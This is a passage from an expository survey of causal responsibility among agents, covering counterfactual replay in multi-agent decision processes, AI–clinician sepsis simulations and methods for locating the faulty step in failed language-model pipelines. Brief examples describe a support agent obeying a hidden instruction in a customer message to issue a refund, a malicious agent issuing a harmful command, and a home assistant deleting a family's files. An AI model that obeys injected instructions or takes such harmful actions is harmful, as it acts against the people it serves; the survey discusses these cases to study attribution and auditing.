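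*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) suggests the definition of harm by Beckers and colleagues as a starting point for safety specifications that developers could verify against a world model. A proof that a system meets such a specification would cover only outcomes worse than the chosen default. For example, a home assistant could delete all of a family's files and still meet the specification if the default is that the files may be lost at any time.

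## Blame among agents that act in sequence

In the two running cases, each agent makes one decision, but agents on longer tasks act many times, see only part of the situation and react to one another. To find out which action caused a failure, we need to know what the other agents would have done if that action had been different.

### Replaying a run with the same luck

The standard model of such a task is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. The task has a state, such as the contents of a shared server. At each step, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the current state and every agent's action. Each agent gets its own partial observation of the state. An agent's information state is the information it uses to choose an action, and its policy gives the probability of each action in each information state.

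These probabilities describe what tends to follow an action, but not what would have followed it on one occasion. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, therefore rewrite the process as a causal model. They put all the chance into separate noise variables, which leaves ordinary equations for everything else:

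- State = a function of the previous state, the previous actions and noise
- Observation = a function of the state and noise
- Information = a function of the agent's previous information, its previous action, its new observation and noise
- Action = a function of the agent's information and noise

The noise values are the context, and together with the equations they determine the run. A counterfactual run keeps the same noise, changes one action and recalculates everything that follows. In a card game, for example, the deck stays in the same order.

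### Why chance leaves the answer open

Nobody observes the noise directly, and many causal models fit the same probabilities. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) illustrates this problem using an action with four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the actual action | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
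| Probability after the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

One way to model the noise is to give each outcome a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 whose length equals its probability, then pick a point at random. Suppose outcome 2 occurred. If the outcomes are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the point must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, and under the alternative action the same point would have given outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it would have given outcome 4. Both orders give the same probabilities for each action, so no amount of data can show which is right.

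The first answer is odd because the alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with a condition called counterfactual stability, which allows the outcome to change from i to j only if the alternative action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i.

They then propose the Gumbel-max model, which satisfies this condition. It gives each outcome j a score, log P(j) + gⱼ, where the gⱼ are independent draws from a bell-shaped curve called the Gumbel distribution. The outcome with the highest score occurs. For a counterfactual run, we sample draws that would have produced the actual outcome, change the probabilities and see which score is now highest. In the example, outcome 2 would still have occurred with a probability of about 77%, and outcome 4 would have replaced it with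 a probability of about 23%.

The Gumbel-max assumption therefore gives a definite counterfactual probability for any process with a finite list of outcomes, using only probabilities that we can estimate. However, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) notes that other models also satisfy counterfactual stability, and that we can rule them out only by adding a further assumption from the theory of choice.

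*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives a case where the Gumbel-max answer looks wrong. An outcome was possible in the actual run and did not occur, yet the model raises its counterfactual probability from 0.60 to 0.65. The paper instead calculates the range of answers across all compatible models. With no further assumptions, the range in this case is 0 to 1, which is useless. Requiring counterfactual stability and forbidding increases of this kind narrows it to exactly 0.60. The method avoids choosing a single model, but it still needs assumptions that data cannot test.

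Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, also allow for errors in the estimated probabilities. They look for the fewest changes of action that would have led to a better result under every model not ruled out.

An inaccurate model of the environment can distort blame as much as an inaccurate model of the noise. Oberst and Sontag tested a treatment policy for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 1,000 simulated patients. About 10% of the patients died but, according to the counterfactual runs, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because it had no variable for glucose. The counterfactual runs were useful for showing a doctor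 where to look, but anyone who used them to assign blame in this case would have blamed the wrong policy.

### Agents that react to each other

Triantafyllou and colleagues use two stories about poison to argue that, even when the noise is known, the usual tests give wrong results for agents that respond to events.

In the first example, an assassin can poison a victim's water at step 1 and at step 2. The assassin's policy is to poison the water unless it already contains poison. The assassin poisons it at step 1 and does nothing at step 2, and the victim dies. Undoing the first poisoning would not save the victim, because the assassin would then poison the water at step 2. The but-for cause is therefore the combination of poisoning the water at step 1 and *not* poisoning it at step 2, which strangely puts part of the blame on leaving the water alone.

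In the second story, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, but it works only if the poison is in the same drink. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. The modified Halpern–Pearl version lets us hold fixed that the poison is in the wine. The victim would then have lived if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, so the bodyguard's choice is a cause of death. But the bodyguard had no control over the result, because the assassin would then have poisoned the water.

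Ranking by normality does not help. If we treat it as abnormal for an assassin to poison the same drink after seeing the antidote, we exclude every witness in which the victim lives, so the death has no cause.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose two properties that a definition should have:

- **Counterfactual Eligibility.** An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the witness scenario as it had when it acted. The assassin's inaction at step 2 fails, because the assassin left the water alone after learning that it already contained poison.
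- **Actual Cause-Witness Minimality.** The cause and the actions held fixed should together contain nothing unnecessary. The bodyguard's choice fails, because its witness also involves the assassin's poisoning of the wine, and changing that action would have saved the victim without any change by the bodyguard.

Their own definition divides a but-for cause, which is a smallest set of action changes that would have prevented the outcome, into two parts. The actual cause consists of the actions that the agents would have taken with the same information. The remaining actions form the contingency, the supposition under which we test the cause. Unlike the modified version, this definition allows the actions in the contingency to take values they never had.

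| Story | But-for | Modified HP | New definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assassin who would try again | First poisoning together with later inaction | First poisoning | First poisoning |
| Assassin who watches the bodyguard | Poisoning the wine | Poisoning the wine, and separately the bodyguard's choice | Poisoning the wine |

Case 1 exposes a weakness in the new definition. If agent B checks for the folder and issues a delete command only when it finds one, B does nothing because the folder is gone. Without A's deletion, B would have had different information, so its inaction belongs to the contingency and A's deletion is the only cause. If B instead issues the command on schedule without checking, its information is the same either way, and preventing the loss still requires changing both agents' actions. Under the new definition, those actions are then a joint cause, although B deleted nothing.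 The ordinary modified version avoids this by holding fixed that B's command had no effect, but Triantafyllou and colleagues allow only actions in the contingency. Their definition is better suited to agents that observe one another than to scheduled jobs.

### The card-game test

Triantafyllou and colleagues used a team version of the card game Goofspiel to see how often the definitions disagree. Four players each hold cards numbered 1 to N. In every round, the players see a prize card and each play one card, and the team with the higher total wins the prize. Two agents followed simple rules, such as matching the value of the prize, and played against two opponents who chose partly at random. The researchers analysed 50 games for each N from 4 to 8, all of which the agents lost or drew.

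The outcome of even a small game can have many causes. In one game, all four players had five cards each, matched every prize and finished 0–0. Under the new definition, there were 19 combinations of a cause and a witness that would have given the agents a win.

Each agent had six cards, so the two agents took 12 actions per game. In most games, the modified version counted at least 2 of these actions as parts of causes even though they failed Counterfactual Eligibility, and the but-for test counted at least 3. The but-for test always satisfies the second property, but under the modified version at least 4 causes failed it in most games. Most games had at least 13 causes.

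When Triantafyllou and colleagues corrected the violations, the largest total change in the agents' responsibility was between 50% and 112%, depending on how they calculated responsibility. These figures add the changes for both agents and come from the most affected games, so the usual change could be much smaller. Chockler and Halpern's method, for example, was the most sensitive to violations of the first property, but violations of the second changed its results in only one of 250 games.

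The experiment shows that the choice of definition matters in ordinary play as well as in contrived stories. It can't show that the new definition is right, because mistakes are defined by the two properties, and the new definition satisfies both by design.

### No credit for planning to try again

For agents that act several times, the usual degree of responsibility becomes m/k, where m is the number of the agent's actions in the cause and k is the total number of actions in the cause and the contingency. An agent involved in several causes gets the highest of the values those causes give.

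The degree of responsibility is lower for a more determined assassin. An assassin who poisons the water and would not have tried again has a degree of 1, while one who would have tried again has a degree of 1/2, because the second attempt adds an action to the contingency.

Triantafyllou and colleagues fix this by leaving the agent's own contingency actions out of k, so both assassins get a responsibility of 1. An agent can no longer reduce its responsibility by adopting a policy that would have made more mistakes. But other agents' contingency actions still count toward k, so agent A gets 1/2 if agent B would have deleted the folder after checking for it.

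They also replace the highest value with a weighted average over all causes and witnesses, because an agent that could have changed the outcome in many ways had more power over it. How much responsibility each agent gets depends on the weights chosen. In the 0–0 game, the larger share moved from one agent to the other as the average included more of the alternative actions and contingencies.

### Searching larger games

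The Goofspiel results came from an exhaustive search, which is too slow for larger games. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) developed a faster search in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*. It is based on Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores promising branches.

At each branch of the search tree, the program picks a time step, then an agent, then a different action for that agent, and either stops there or adds another change. When a set of changes turns a loss into a win, the program discards branches that would add to that set, because the larger sets cannot be minimal. It guides the search with scores for how much responsibility a set of changes would give to an agent and how much closer the set would bring the team to winning.

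They tested the method on Goofspiel, Euchre and Spades, considering at most four changed actions at a time. In Euchre with ten cards each, the method found the exact degrees of responsibility within about 420,000 simulated steps, while an exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion steps. In the largest version of Goofspiel, with 13 cards each, it matched the best available lower limits on responsibility in 96% of attempts.

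These results assume that the noise is known. When it was unknown, Triantafyllou and Radanovic sampled ten possible sets of noise values and averaged the results. In more than 75% of attempts, every agent's score was within 0.25 of the correct one. That margin is wide for scores between 0 and 1, since it could turn 1/2 into 1/4. More computing time would not always have helped, because the record of a game may not contain enough information to identify the noise.

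We can avoid this problem by judging the agents' strategies instead of a particular run. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) does this by combining an adapted NESS test with the Shapley value. In its example, two cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If they had braked, the first car would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop, and the second a 60% chance.

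Mu and Najib calculate the lowest chance of a crash that the cars could still achieve once some of their strategies are fixed. It is 0.12 if both cars can still brake, 0.6 if only the second can, 0.2 if only the first can, and 1 if neither can. The first car's share is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because the first car was better able to stop. The shares add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided. But the calculation cannot include evidence about this particular crash, such as a patch of ice that would have stopped the first car's brakes from working.

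### Effects that run through other agents

An action may matter mainly because of how others would have responded to it. Suppose an AI recommends a treatment for sepsis, a clinician accepts or overrides it, and the patient dies. A different recommendation might have saved the patient because it was a better treatment, or because the clinician would have overridden it and chosen a better one. A but-for test gives the same result in both cases.

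Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, separate the two possibilities with three versions of the run:

1. The AI makes the different recommendation, and everyone responds naturally. We note what the clinician does.
2. The AI makes its actual recommendation. We note what the AI does afterwards.
3. The AI makes its actual recommendation and repeats its later actions from the second version, while the clinician acts as in the first.

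The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the third version and the second, which is what actually happened. An older method, path-specific effects, compares only two versions and can miss the clinician's influence. If the clinician overrides the AI whenever the patient is in critical condition, regardless of what the AI recommends, the older method gives an effect of zero, even though a different recommendation might have changed the patient's condition and therefore the clinician's later decisions.

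The researchers tested the measure in a simulator where the AI recommended one of eight treatments in each round. A trust setting controlled how often the clinician overrode the AI. For runs in which the patient died, they selected alternative actions that would have raised the chance of survival by at least 0.8. With trust at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly 40% of the AI's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. Much of the apparent effect of the AI's choice would therefore have come through the clinician. The clinician-specific effect correctly fell to zero when the clinician always followed the AI, while the path-specific measure could still be positive.

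These calculations replace the Gumbel-max assumption with noise monotonicity, which in effect puts the outcomes in a fixed order. Oberst and Sontag's example showed how much can depend on that order. In a separate game where the researchers knew the correct order, some wrong orders produced large errors. The trends in the sepsis test, however, stayed similar under five other randomly chosen sets of orders.

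### Dividing an effect between agents and the environment

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2024) uses the same idea to divide the whole effect of an action. In one simulated case, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation at step 10 and the treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the recommendation and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of using mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. In the table, the later decisions are changed first and the treatment second.

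| Treatment at step 10 | Later decisions | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | Actual | 0 |
| Actual | As they would have been after the override | 0.374 |
| Override | As they would have been after the override | 0.82 |

The first increase, 0.374, is the effect that runs through the agents' later decisions, or 45.6% of the total. The second, 0.446, is the effect that runs through the patient's condition, or 54.4%. The paper's formula expresses the second part as a loss, by asking how much success we would lose if the override no longer reached the patient, and subtracts it:

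Total effect = effect through agents − reverse effect through states

The order in which we measure the two effects matters. We could instead measure the effect through the patient first, by changing the treatment and holding all later decisions at their actual values. That effect and the effect through agents need not add up to the total effect, and in one of the paper's tests they did not.

A further step uses the Shapley value to divide the agents' part between the AI and the clinician. It divides the patient's part among later states according to how much each state reduces uncertainty about the effect. In the sepsis case, almost all the uncertainty came from the patient's condition at step 13, so an investigator would know to check the prediction of that condition most carefully.

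The division can also help assign blame. A clinician who has never worked with this version of the AI should foresee how a treatment affects the patient, but perhaps not how the AI will respond later. If we leave out the part of the effect that runs through the AI's responses, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame instead of all of it. This is reasonable only if the AI's responses were unpredictable, which the decomposition cannot establish.

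It can also overlook agents that work through others. In another test, a language model acted as a planner, telling two simulated robots which objects to collect and where to take them. The researchers made one robot pick up a green object instead of the pink one it had been told to fetch, and the planner responded by sending that robot to a different destination. The robot received all of the agents' share of the effect and the planner received none, because the planner could not change the environment directly. By the same reasoning, any agent that only gives instructions would receive no share, even if the others followed them exactly.

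## Finding the faulty step in language-model pipelines

In the card-game and sepsis experiments, researchers could replay a run in a simulator with one action changed. A developer with a pipeline of several language models often has only a log of what each model wrote and did. Failure attribution means finding which agent and which step made the task fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined this problem and released a dataset for it.

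They look for a decisive error, which is a step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a successful one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, write this as a formula. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ(i,t) be the run we get by correcting agent i's action at step t, keeping the earlier steps and letting the later ones respond. The action is a decisive error when:

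Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

If several steps meet this condition, the answer is the earliest of them, together with the agent that took it.

### Who&When and later benchmarks

The dataset, called Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. In 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled the team of agents, and the logs of these runs average 8.7 steps. The other 58 runs come from hand-built systems such as Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web or write code. These runs have logs that average 51.6 steps. For each run, human annotators labelled one agent and one step as responsible for the failure.

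In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of asking a language model which agent made the error and at which step. They gave it the whole log at once, took it through the log step by step, or repeatedly asked it which half contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. In a later comparison by Wang, Wu and colleagues, a model that read the whole log found the right step in 13.5% of the short runs, compared with 19.1% for random guessing.

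Scores were much higher by November 2026, when *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) tested eleven methods on the same 184 runs. The paper's own method had the best overall step accuracy, at 46.7%, and found the right agent in 66.3% of runs. These figures come from GLM-5.3-Flash. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a frontier model, did about as well on steps (46.2%) and slightly better on agents (69.6%). On LongRCA, a newer benchmark of 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps, the best method found the exact step in only 23.6% of runs and came within five steps in 36.2%.

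Uncertain labels may be one reason why the stronger model did not find more of the steps, since a method can be marked wrong for a reasonable answer. The annotators of Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled the final ones by discussion. When there were several mistakes, the guidelines told them to choose the "most serious" one, which need not be the earliest. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) say in *Who Broke the System?* that agreement between annotators on such tasks is often low. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), a study of losses by financial agents, cites another benchmark, MP-Bench, whose creators argue that a failure often has several plausible explanations and that benchmarks should not treat one as uniquely correct.

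Who&When Pro avoids some of this uncertainty by replaying a run up to a chosen step, inserting one error there and letting the agents continue. This produced 12,326 labels. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) found the right step in 80.9% of the Magentic-One runs with inserted errors, but in only 31.0% of the hand-built runs in Who&When, where the errors arose naturally. Many of the runs with inserted errors are much shorter, which probably explains part of the gap.

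Inserted errors also cause problems. Before testing, Guo and colleagues had to remove a progress record from the Magentic-One logs because it revealed the inserted step in 636 of 811 runs. *DeFA* (2026) notes that even in this dataset, some runs have more than one acceptable answer.

### A but-for test with an "earliest" rule

The formula for a decisive error applies the but-for test to one step at a time. The "earliest" rule then selects the first step that passes. The definition therefore has the weaknesses of the but-for test, and the rule adds another weakness.

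Suppose a team of agents writes a report that must contain a population figure and a date. One agent gets the population wrong, another gets the date wrong, and either mistake is enough to fail the task. If only one were corrected, the task would still fail, so neither mistake is decisive under the definition. An annotator who has to name one step must therefore choose without guidance from the definition.

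Suppose a coding agent introduces a fault and a single careless reviewer approves the code. The run would have succeeded if the agent had written correct code, or if the reviewer had rejected the code and the agent had then fixed it. Both steps therefore pass the but-for test, but the "earliest" rule selects only the coding agent and leaves out the reviewer. With two careless reviewers, as in running case 2, neither approval passes the but-for test, so the fault is the only decisive error even without the rule.

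The table compares these verdicts with those of the modified Halpern–Pearl definition and the NESS test.

| Failed run | Decisive error | Modified HP | NESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong population and wrong date | None | The two errors together | Each error |
| Fault approved by one reviewer | The fault | The fault, and separately the approval | The fault and the approval |
| Fault approved by two reviewers (case 2) | The fault | The fault, and separately the two approvals together | The fault and each approval |
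| Agent A deletes a folder that B would have deleted (case 1) | None | A's deletion | A's deletion |

The definition also depends on what counts as an error. In many runs, the first agent could have saved the task by somehow writing the correct final answer at step 1. If that counted as a correction, step 1 would almost always count as the faulty step. We therefore need a standard for what the agent should have done with the information it had. *DeFA* applies one by checking whether a correct alternative was feasible at the step in question.

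### Estimating the counterfactual from a log

Asking a language model to read the log and judge what a correction would have done takes the least computation. Xia and colleagues do this with a method called AgentLocate. One model proposes which agent and step were at fault, and three evaluators with different instructions reread the log and vote, with votes weighted by confidence. The researchers then fine-tune the first model on this feedback. With a 7-billion-parameter model, step accuracy on the short runs was 38.1%, compared with 19.1% for simply showing the model the whole log.

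AgentLocate never reruns the task with the correction made. Its model estimates the effect from the text, so it can easily mistake where an error appears for where it began. Xia and colleagues found that models often wrongly selected agents that retrieve or verify information, such as one called Verification Expert. They suggest that earlier mistakes first become visible in these agents' work. But these agents were also among the most common true sources of failure, so a developer cannot simply discount them.

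Luo and colleagues' method, CoLFA, shortens the model's input. It starts from the agent that produced the final answer and traces back through handoffs between agents and through distinctive numbers or phrases that recur in the log. The model receives these steps in detail and a short overview of the rest. On Who&When, CoLFA used about 7,000 tokens per run, fewer than any of the ten other methods tested.

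Another approach builds a dependency graph before looking for the error. The method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, published in February 2026 and called CHIEF, works in three stages:

1. A language model divides the run into subtasks and records what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained. It then links steps where one used the output of another.
2. The model writes a standard for each subtask, including its goal and what would count as success. Working back from the end, it looks for subtasks that fell short, then for the agents and steps within them that did.
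3. The model screens these steps. It removes a step if the error was already present in its input, and ignores an error that a later step corrected.

When given the correct answers to the tasks, CHIEF found the faulty step in 52.0% of the short runs and 29.3% of the long ones. When Luo and colleagues reran it with two other models, the figures fell to 36.5% and 41.3% on the short runs, and to 13.8% and 10.3% on the long ones. CHIEF's accuracy therefore seems to depend heavily on which model builds the graph, or on details of how researchers run the method.

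Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, a paper from September, add simulated corrections to a graph. A model writes a corrected version of the whole run. To score step i, the method joins the corrected steps up to i to the original steps after it, and asks a model to simulate the result. The score is the improvement over correcting only the steps before i:

Score of step i = S(i) − S(i − 1)

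S(i) measures how close the simulated answer is to the right one after the first i corrections. A model then chooses among the steps that have positive scores and are close in the graph to the step it first flagged as possibly faulty.

Wang, Wang and colleagues also change the definition to cover runs that no single correction would make successful. In those runs, the decisive error is the step whose correction reduces the failure most. In one of their examples, agents had to find a character missing from a computer program. At step 8, a web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language, and the orchestrator passed them on at step 9. At step 12, an assistant made up a solution from them. DCFA selects step 12 because correcting it brings the simulated answer closest to the right one.

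The new definition does not help with the report if a partly correct report is worth nothing, because correcting either mistake alone would not reduce the failure, so the two are tied. DCFA's score breaks the tie by the order of the mistakes. Correcting the first brings no improvement and correcting the second as well brings all of it, so the later agent gets the whole score, although each mistake was enough to fail the task.

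A third method, FAMAS, runs the same task repeatedly and compares the runs statistically. The table gives the best step accuracy reported for each method on Who&When. The language models differed between studies, and Guo and colleagues did not supply the correct answers, so small differences in accuracy are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

| Method | Evidence | Short runs | Long runs |
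|---|---|---|---|
| CoLFA | Selected parts of the log | 54.8% | 32.8% |
| BLADE | Log and dependency graph | 54.0% | 31.0% |
| DCFA | Graph and simulated corrections | 53.2% | 31.0% |
| CHIEF | Dependency graph | 52.0% | 29.3% |
| FAMAS | Repeated runs | 23.8% | 41.4% |

FAMAS does best on the long runs, where there is more behaviour to compare, but it used about 432,000 tokens on each, almost eight times as many as CHIEF. It finds what tends to accompany failure across many attempts, which is closer to general causation than to the cause of a particular failure.

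### Resampling a step

The most direct way to test a step is to change it and run the rest of the task again. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, published in June, presents a tool that does this. The tool can force a different action, replace the result of a tool call, edit the history the agent sees, or switch to another model from that point on. For attribution, it uses a simpler change called resampling. It keeps everything before step k as it was, asks the same model to make the decision at k again, and lets the run continue. Because language models choose partly at random, the tool repeats this many times and measures how often the run fails:

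Effect of step k = failure in the observed run − share of failures after resampling k

The observed run failed, so the first term is 1. The tool also reports a confidence interval for each effect.

In Shah's main example, a customer sends a support agent a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the customer's order, decides to grant the refund, issues it and then confirms it in a polite message. Suppose that the agent would fall for the trick in 30% of attempts, and that it always carries out a refund once it has decided on one. Resampling then gives these results:

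| Resampled step | Share of wrong refunds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 30% | 0.7 |
| Decide to refund | 30% | 0.7 |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Looking up the order has a large effect even though nothing was wrong with that step, because resampling it makes the agent redo every later decision, including the faulty one. The size of the effect therefore cannot identify the faulty step. Shah instead chooses the *latest* step whose confidence interval excludes zero, which is the last point at which deciding again could still have saved the run. In this example, that step is the decision to refund.

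This rule is almost the reverse of the one in Who&When. Suppose a coding agent introduces a fault in 20% of attempts and a reviewer misses half of all faults. After a run in which the coding agent introduced a fault and the reviewer missed it, resampling the coding agent's step leads to failure 10% of the time, and resampling the reviewer's step leads to failure 50% of the time. Both effects are well above zero, so Shah's rule selects the reviewer, while the "earliest" rule selects the coding agent. A benchmark based on the "earliest" rule would mark Shah's answer as wrong, although the reviewer was the last agent that could have prevented the failure.

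The rule also gives an answer for the report with two mistakes. Suppose each agent gets its part wrong 30% of the time. Resampling the population step reruns both agents, so the report fails 51% of the time. Resampling the date step leaves the wrong population in place, so the report always fails. Shah's rule selects the population error because the report was certain to fail after it. The second agent's mistake has no measured effect, even though it alone would have been enough to fail the task.

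For failures that involve several steps, the tool samples random orderings of the steps to estimate Shapley values, which Friedenberg and Halpern used to divide blame. It scores a group of steps by holding them at their original actions, resampling the others, and measuring how often the run fails. In the report example, each mistake gets a value of 0.245, so the two agents share the effect equally.

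Shah tested the tool on small artificial models with known answers. In one, only the middle of three steps mattered, and the tool identified it. In another, the run failed only if two particular steps both went wrong, and each went wrong 30% of the time. The true total effect was 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the third. The single-step effects added up to more than the true total because their sum included the shared part of the effect twice.

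These tests show that the calculations work on simple cases, but they give little evidence of how well the tool would do on real failures. Shah used imitation tools that give repeatable results, because rerunning an agent with real tools could send the same emails or issue the same refunds again. Hosted language models also vary between runs even with random sampling turned off, so a rerun may differ for reasons unrelated to the step being tested.

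Resampling has two further weaknesses. An agent that makes the same mistake every time will repeat it when resampled, so the measured effect is zero and the tool cannot find the agent most in need of repair. Forcing a correct action would reveal the mistake, but someone would first have to know the correct action. The choice of step can also depend on the number of reruns. If the agent has a 1% chance of stopping before it issues the refund, a small test will miss this, but a large enough test will detect it and the rule will then select the refund step instead of the decision.

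### Checking the replay

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers cannot tell a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it by reading a log. They cite MAST, an earlier study of failed runs, which found that poor verification is also frequent in successful runs. Finding a careless review in a failed run is therefore weak evidence that the review made a difference to the outcome. They want researchers to rerun the task with the supposed cause changed, or to use a method that others have checked against such reruns.

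Pakhomov and Nijkamp also want evidence that the rerun starts from the same state as the original. In one experiment, they saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and followed a fixed plan instead of using a language model. The saved copies were identical and always behaved like one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the copies did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched the original run.

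The differences did not change the final result in any of the 24 states, so it is unclear how often such errors would lead to a wrong attribution. But comparing the copies with one another would not have revealed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found several methods that rerun tasks, including Shah's, but no reports of how closely the replays matched the original.

### Repairing the pipeline or blaming an agent

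A developer repairing a pipeline wants a change that would have made the run succeed. The but-for test works when one change is enough. Otherwise, the developer needs the smallest set of changes that would work together. If two errors were each enough to cause the failure, the developer has to fix both, and the two together are the cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. *CausalLoss-Fin* takes this approach by looking for the smallest set of messages whose joint repair removes a financial loss.

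Only a rerun can confirm that a repair works. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether correcting the steps their method selects would make the tasks succeed. A repair that saves one run may also do little to prevent failures in later runs. If the developer corrects the coding agent's fault but does not change the careless reviewer, the reviewer can approve another fault in a later run.

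Blame depends on who failed to do what their role required. The NESS test is better for assigning blame because it identifies everyone who contributed, including both reviewers when two were careless. Someone then has to compare each contributor's conduct with the requirements of its role.

Guo and colleagues use a comparison of this kind to attribute failures. In their example, agents had to find which US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. A graph shows that the answer depended on both steps, but not which step was at fault. BLADE therefore checks how each agent used the information it received, and records whether the agent introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one.

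These checks improved step accuracy modestly. In four sets of runs, adding the dependency graph alone changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.5 percentage points, and adding the checks raised it by a further 2.4 to 3.4 points. However, the test labels still mark decisive errors, so the scores do not measure how well BLADE identifies agents that neglected their roles.

*AUDITA* separates causation from blame more fully. Its reports follow the four parts of a negligence claim: what duty the agent had, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach caused the outcome, and what the harm was. It also marks agents that only faithfully passed on someone else's instruction.

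An example in *AUDITA* shows why a causal test cannot settle blame. A malicious agent decides to issue a harmful command only if it receives an ordinary message from an innocent colleague. The harm would not have occurred without the message, so the message is a but-for cause, and it came before the command. But the colleague broke no rule, so *AUDITA* does not classify the colleague as culpable.

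A monitor that should have stopped the command may not appear in the log, because it did nothing. A method that can only choose from recorded steps will then never select it. *AUDITA* handles this by adding a variable for each intervention that an agent had a duty to make but did not make.

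## How language models judge causes

A language model that reads a log and picks out the faulty step is making a causal judgment. Researchers have also studied such judgments by giving models short stories from psychology experiments and comparing their answers with people's. An early comparison, *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), used 144 stories about causation from 20 papers and 62 about whether an act was morally permissible from four other papers. For each story, 25 people answered a yes-or-no question.

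In one story, a merry-go-round horse can support only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy climbs on without permission, and the horse breaks. People tend to say that Billy caused it to break. Two experts marked the causal stories for six factors:

- whether the outcome needed all the events or only one of them
- whether the agent knew what might happen
- whether the norm in the story was a rule or a habit
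- whether the event was normal
- whether it was an act or an omission
- whether it came early or late

Nie and colleagues treated a story as ambiguous if people were split roughly evenly, which happened in 46 of the 144 causal stories. A model's answer could therefore be yes, no or ambiguous. The best model, GPT-4, matched people on 43.1% of the causal stories, compared with about a third for guessing. These models are now several generations old, but the method for examining what explains such a score is still useful.

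The method measures how much weight a model gives each factor. For an abnormal event, for example:

Weight = average chance of "yes" in stories with an abnormal event − average chance of "yes" in stories with a normal one

People gave abnormal events a weight of about 25 percentage points, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave them even more. People also count a broken rule as a cause more readily than a broken habit. The older text-davinci-002 did the same, but text-davinci-003 favoured the broken habit. This reversal can't be seen from the overall agreement scores alone, which were 41.3% for text-davinci-003 and 37.8% for text-davinci-002, a difference within the margin of error.

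Some disagreements between models and people came from the models misreading the story. Nie and colleagues asked four models to explain their answers to ten causal stories that each had answered differently from people. The small text-curie-001 got the facts wrong in eight of its ten explanations and GPT-4 in none, so GPT-4 apparently understood the stories but judged them differently than people did.

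The weights can also hide differences between models and people, because each weight is an average over many kinds of story. In the experiment by Icard and colleagues, breaking a rule raised Billy's causal rating when both people's actions were needed for the outcome, but lowered it when either person's action was enough. A model that raised its rating slightly for every broken rule could have the same average weight as people, but it would raise the rating in the second kind of story, where people lower it.

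### Adding a theory to the model

Many later studies use the causal-judgment task in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tests for language models. Only 141 of the task's 187 questions are about causation, and the other 46 ask whether someone acted intentionally. The labels come from the original psychology experiments.

Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, combined a language model with a fixed set of rules. They call the method HCR-Reasoner, though an earlier version of the paper called it AC-Reason. It has three stages:

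1. The model lists the events in the story that may have contributed to the outcome, whether each one occurred, and in what order.
2. For each event, the model decides whether it was necessary for the outcome, whether it was sufficient, and whether it was an actual cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. It also decides whether the event broke a norm and whether someone intended it.
3. An algorithm turns these findings into a yes or no.

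The rules in the third stage are roughly as follows.

| What the model found | Answer |
|---|---|
| Necessary and sufficient | Yes |
| Not an actual cause | No |
| Sufficient but not necessary | Yes if it came first, or if it tied for first and bears the most responsibility |
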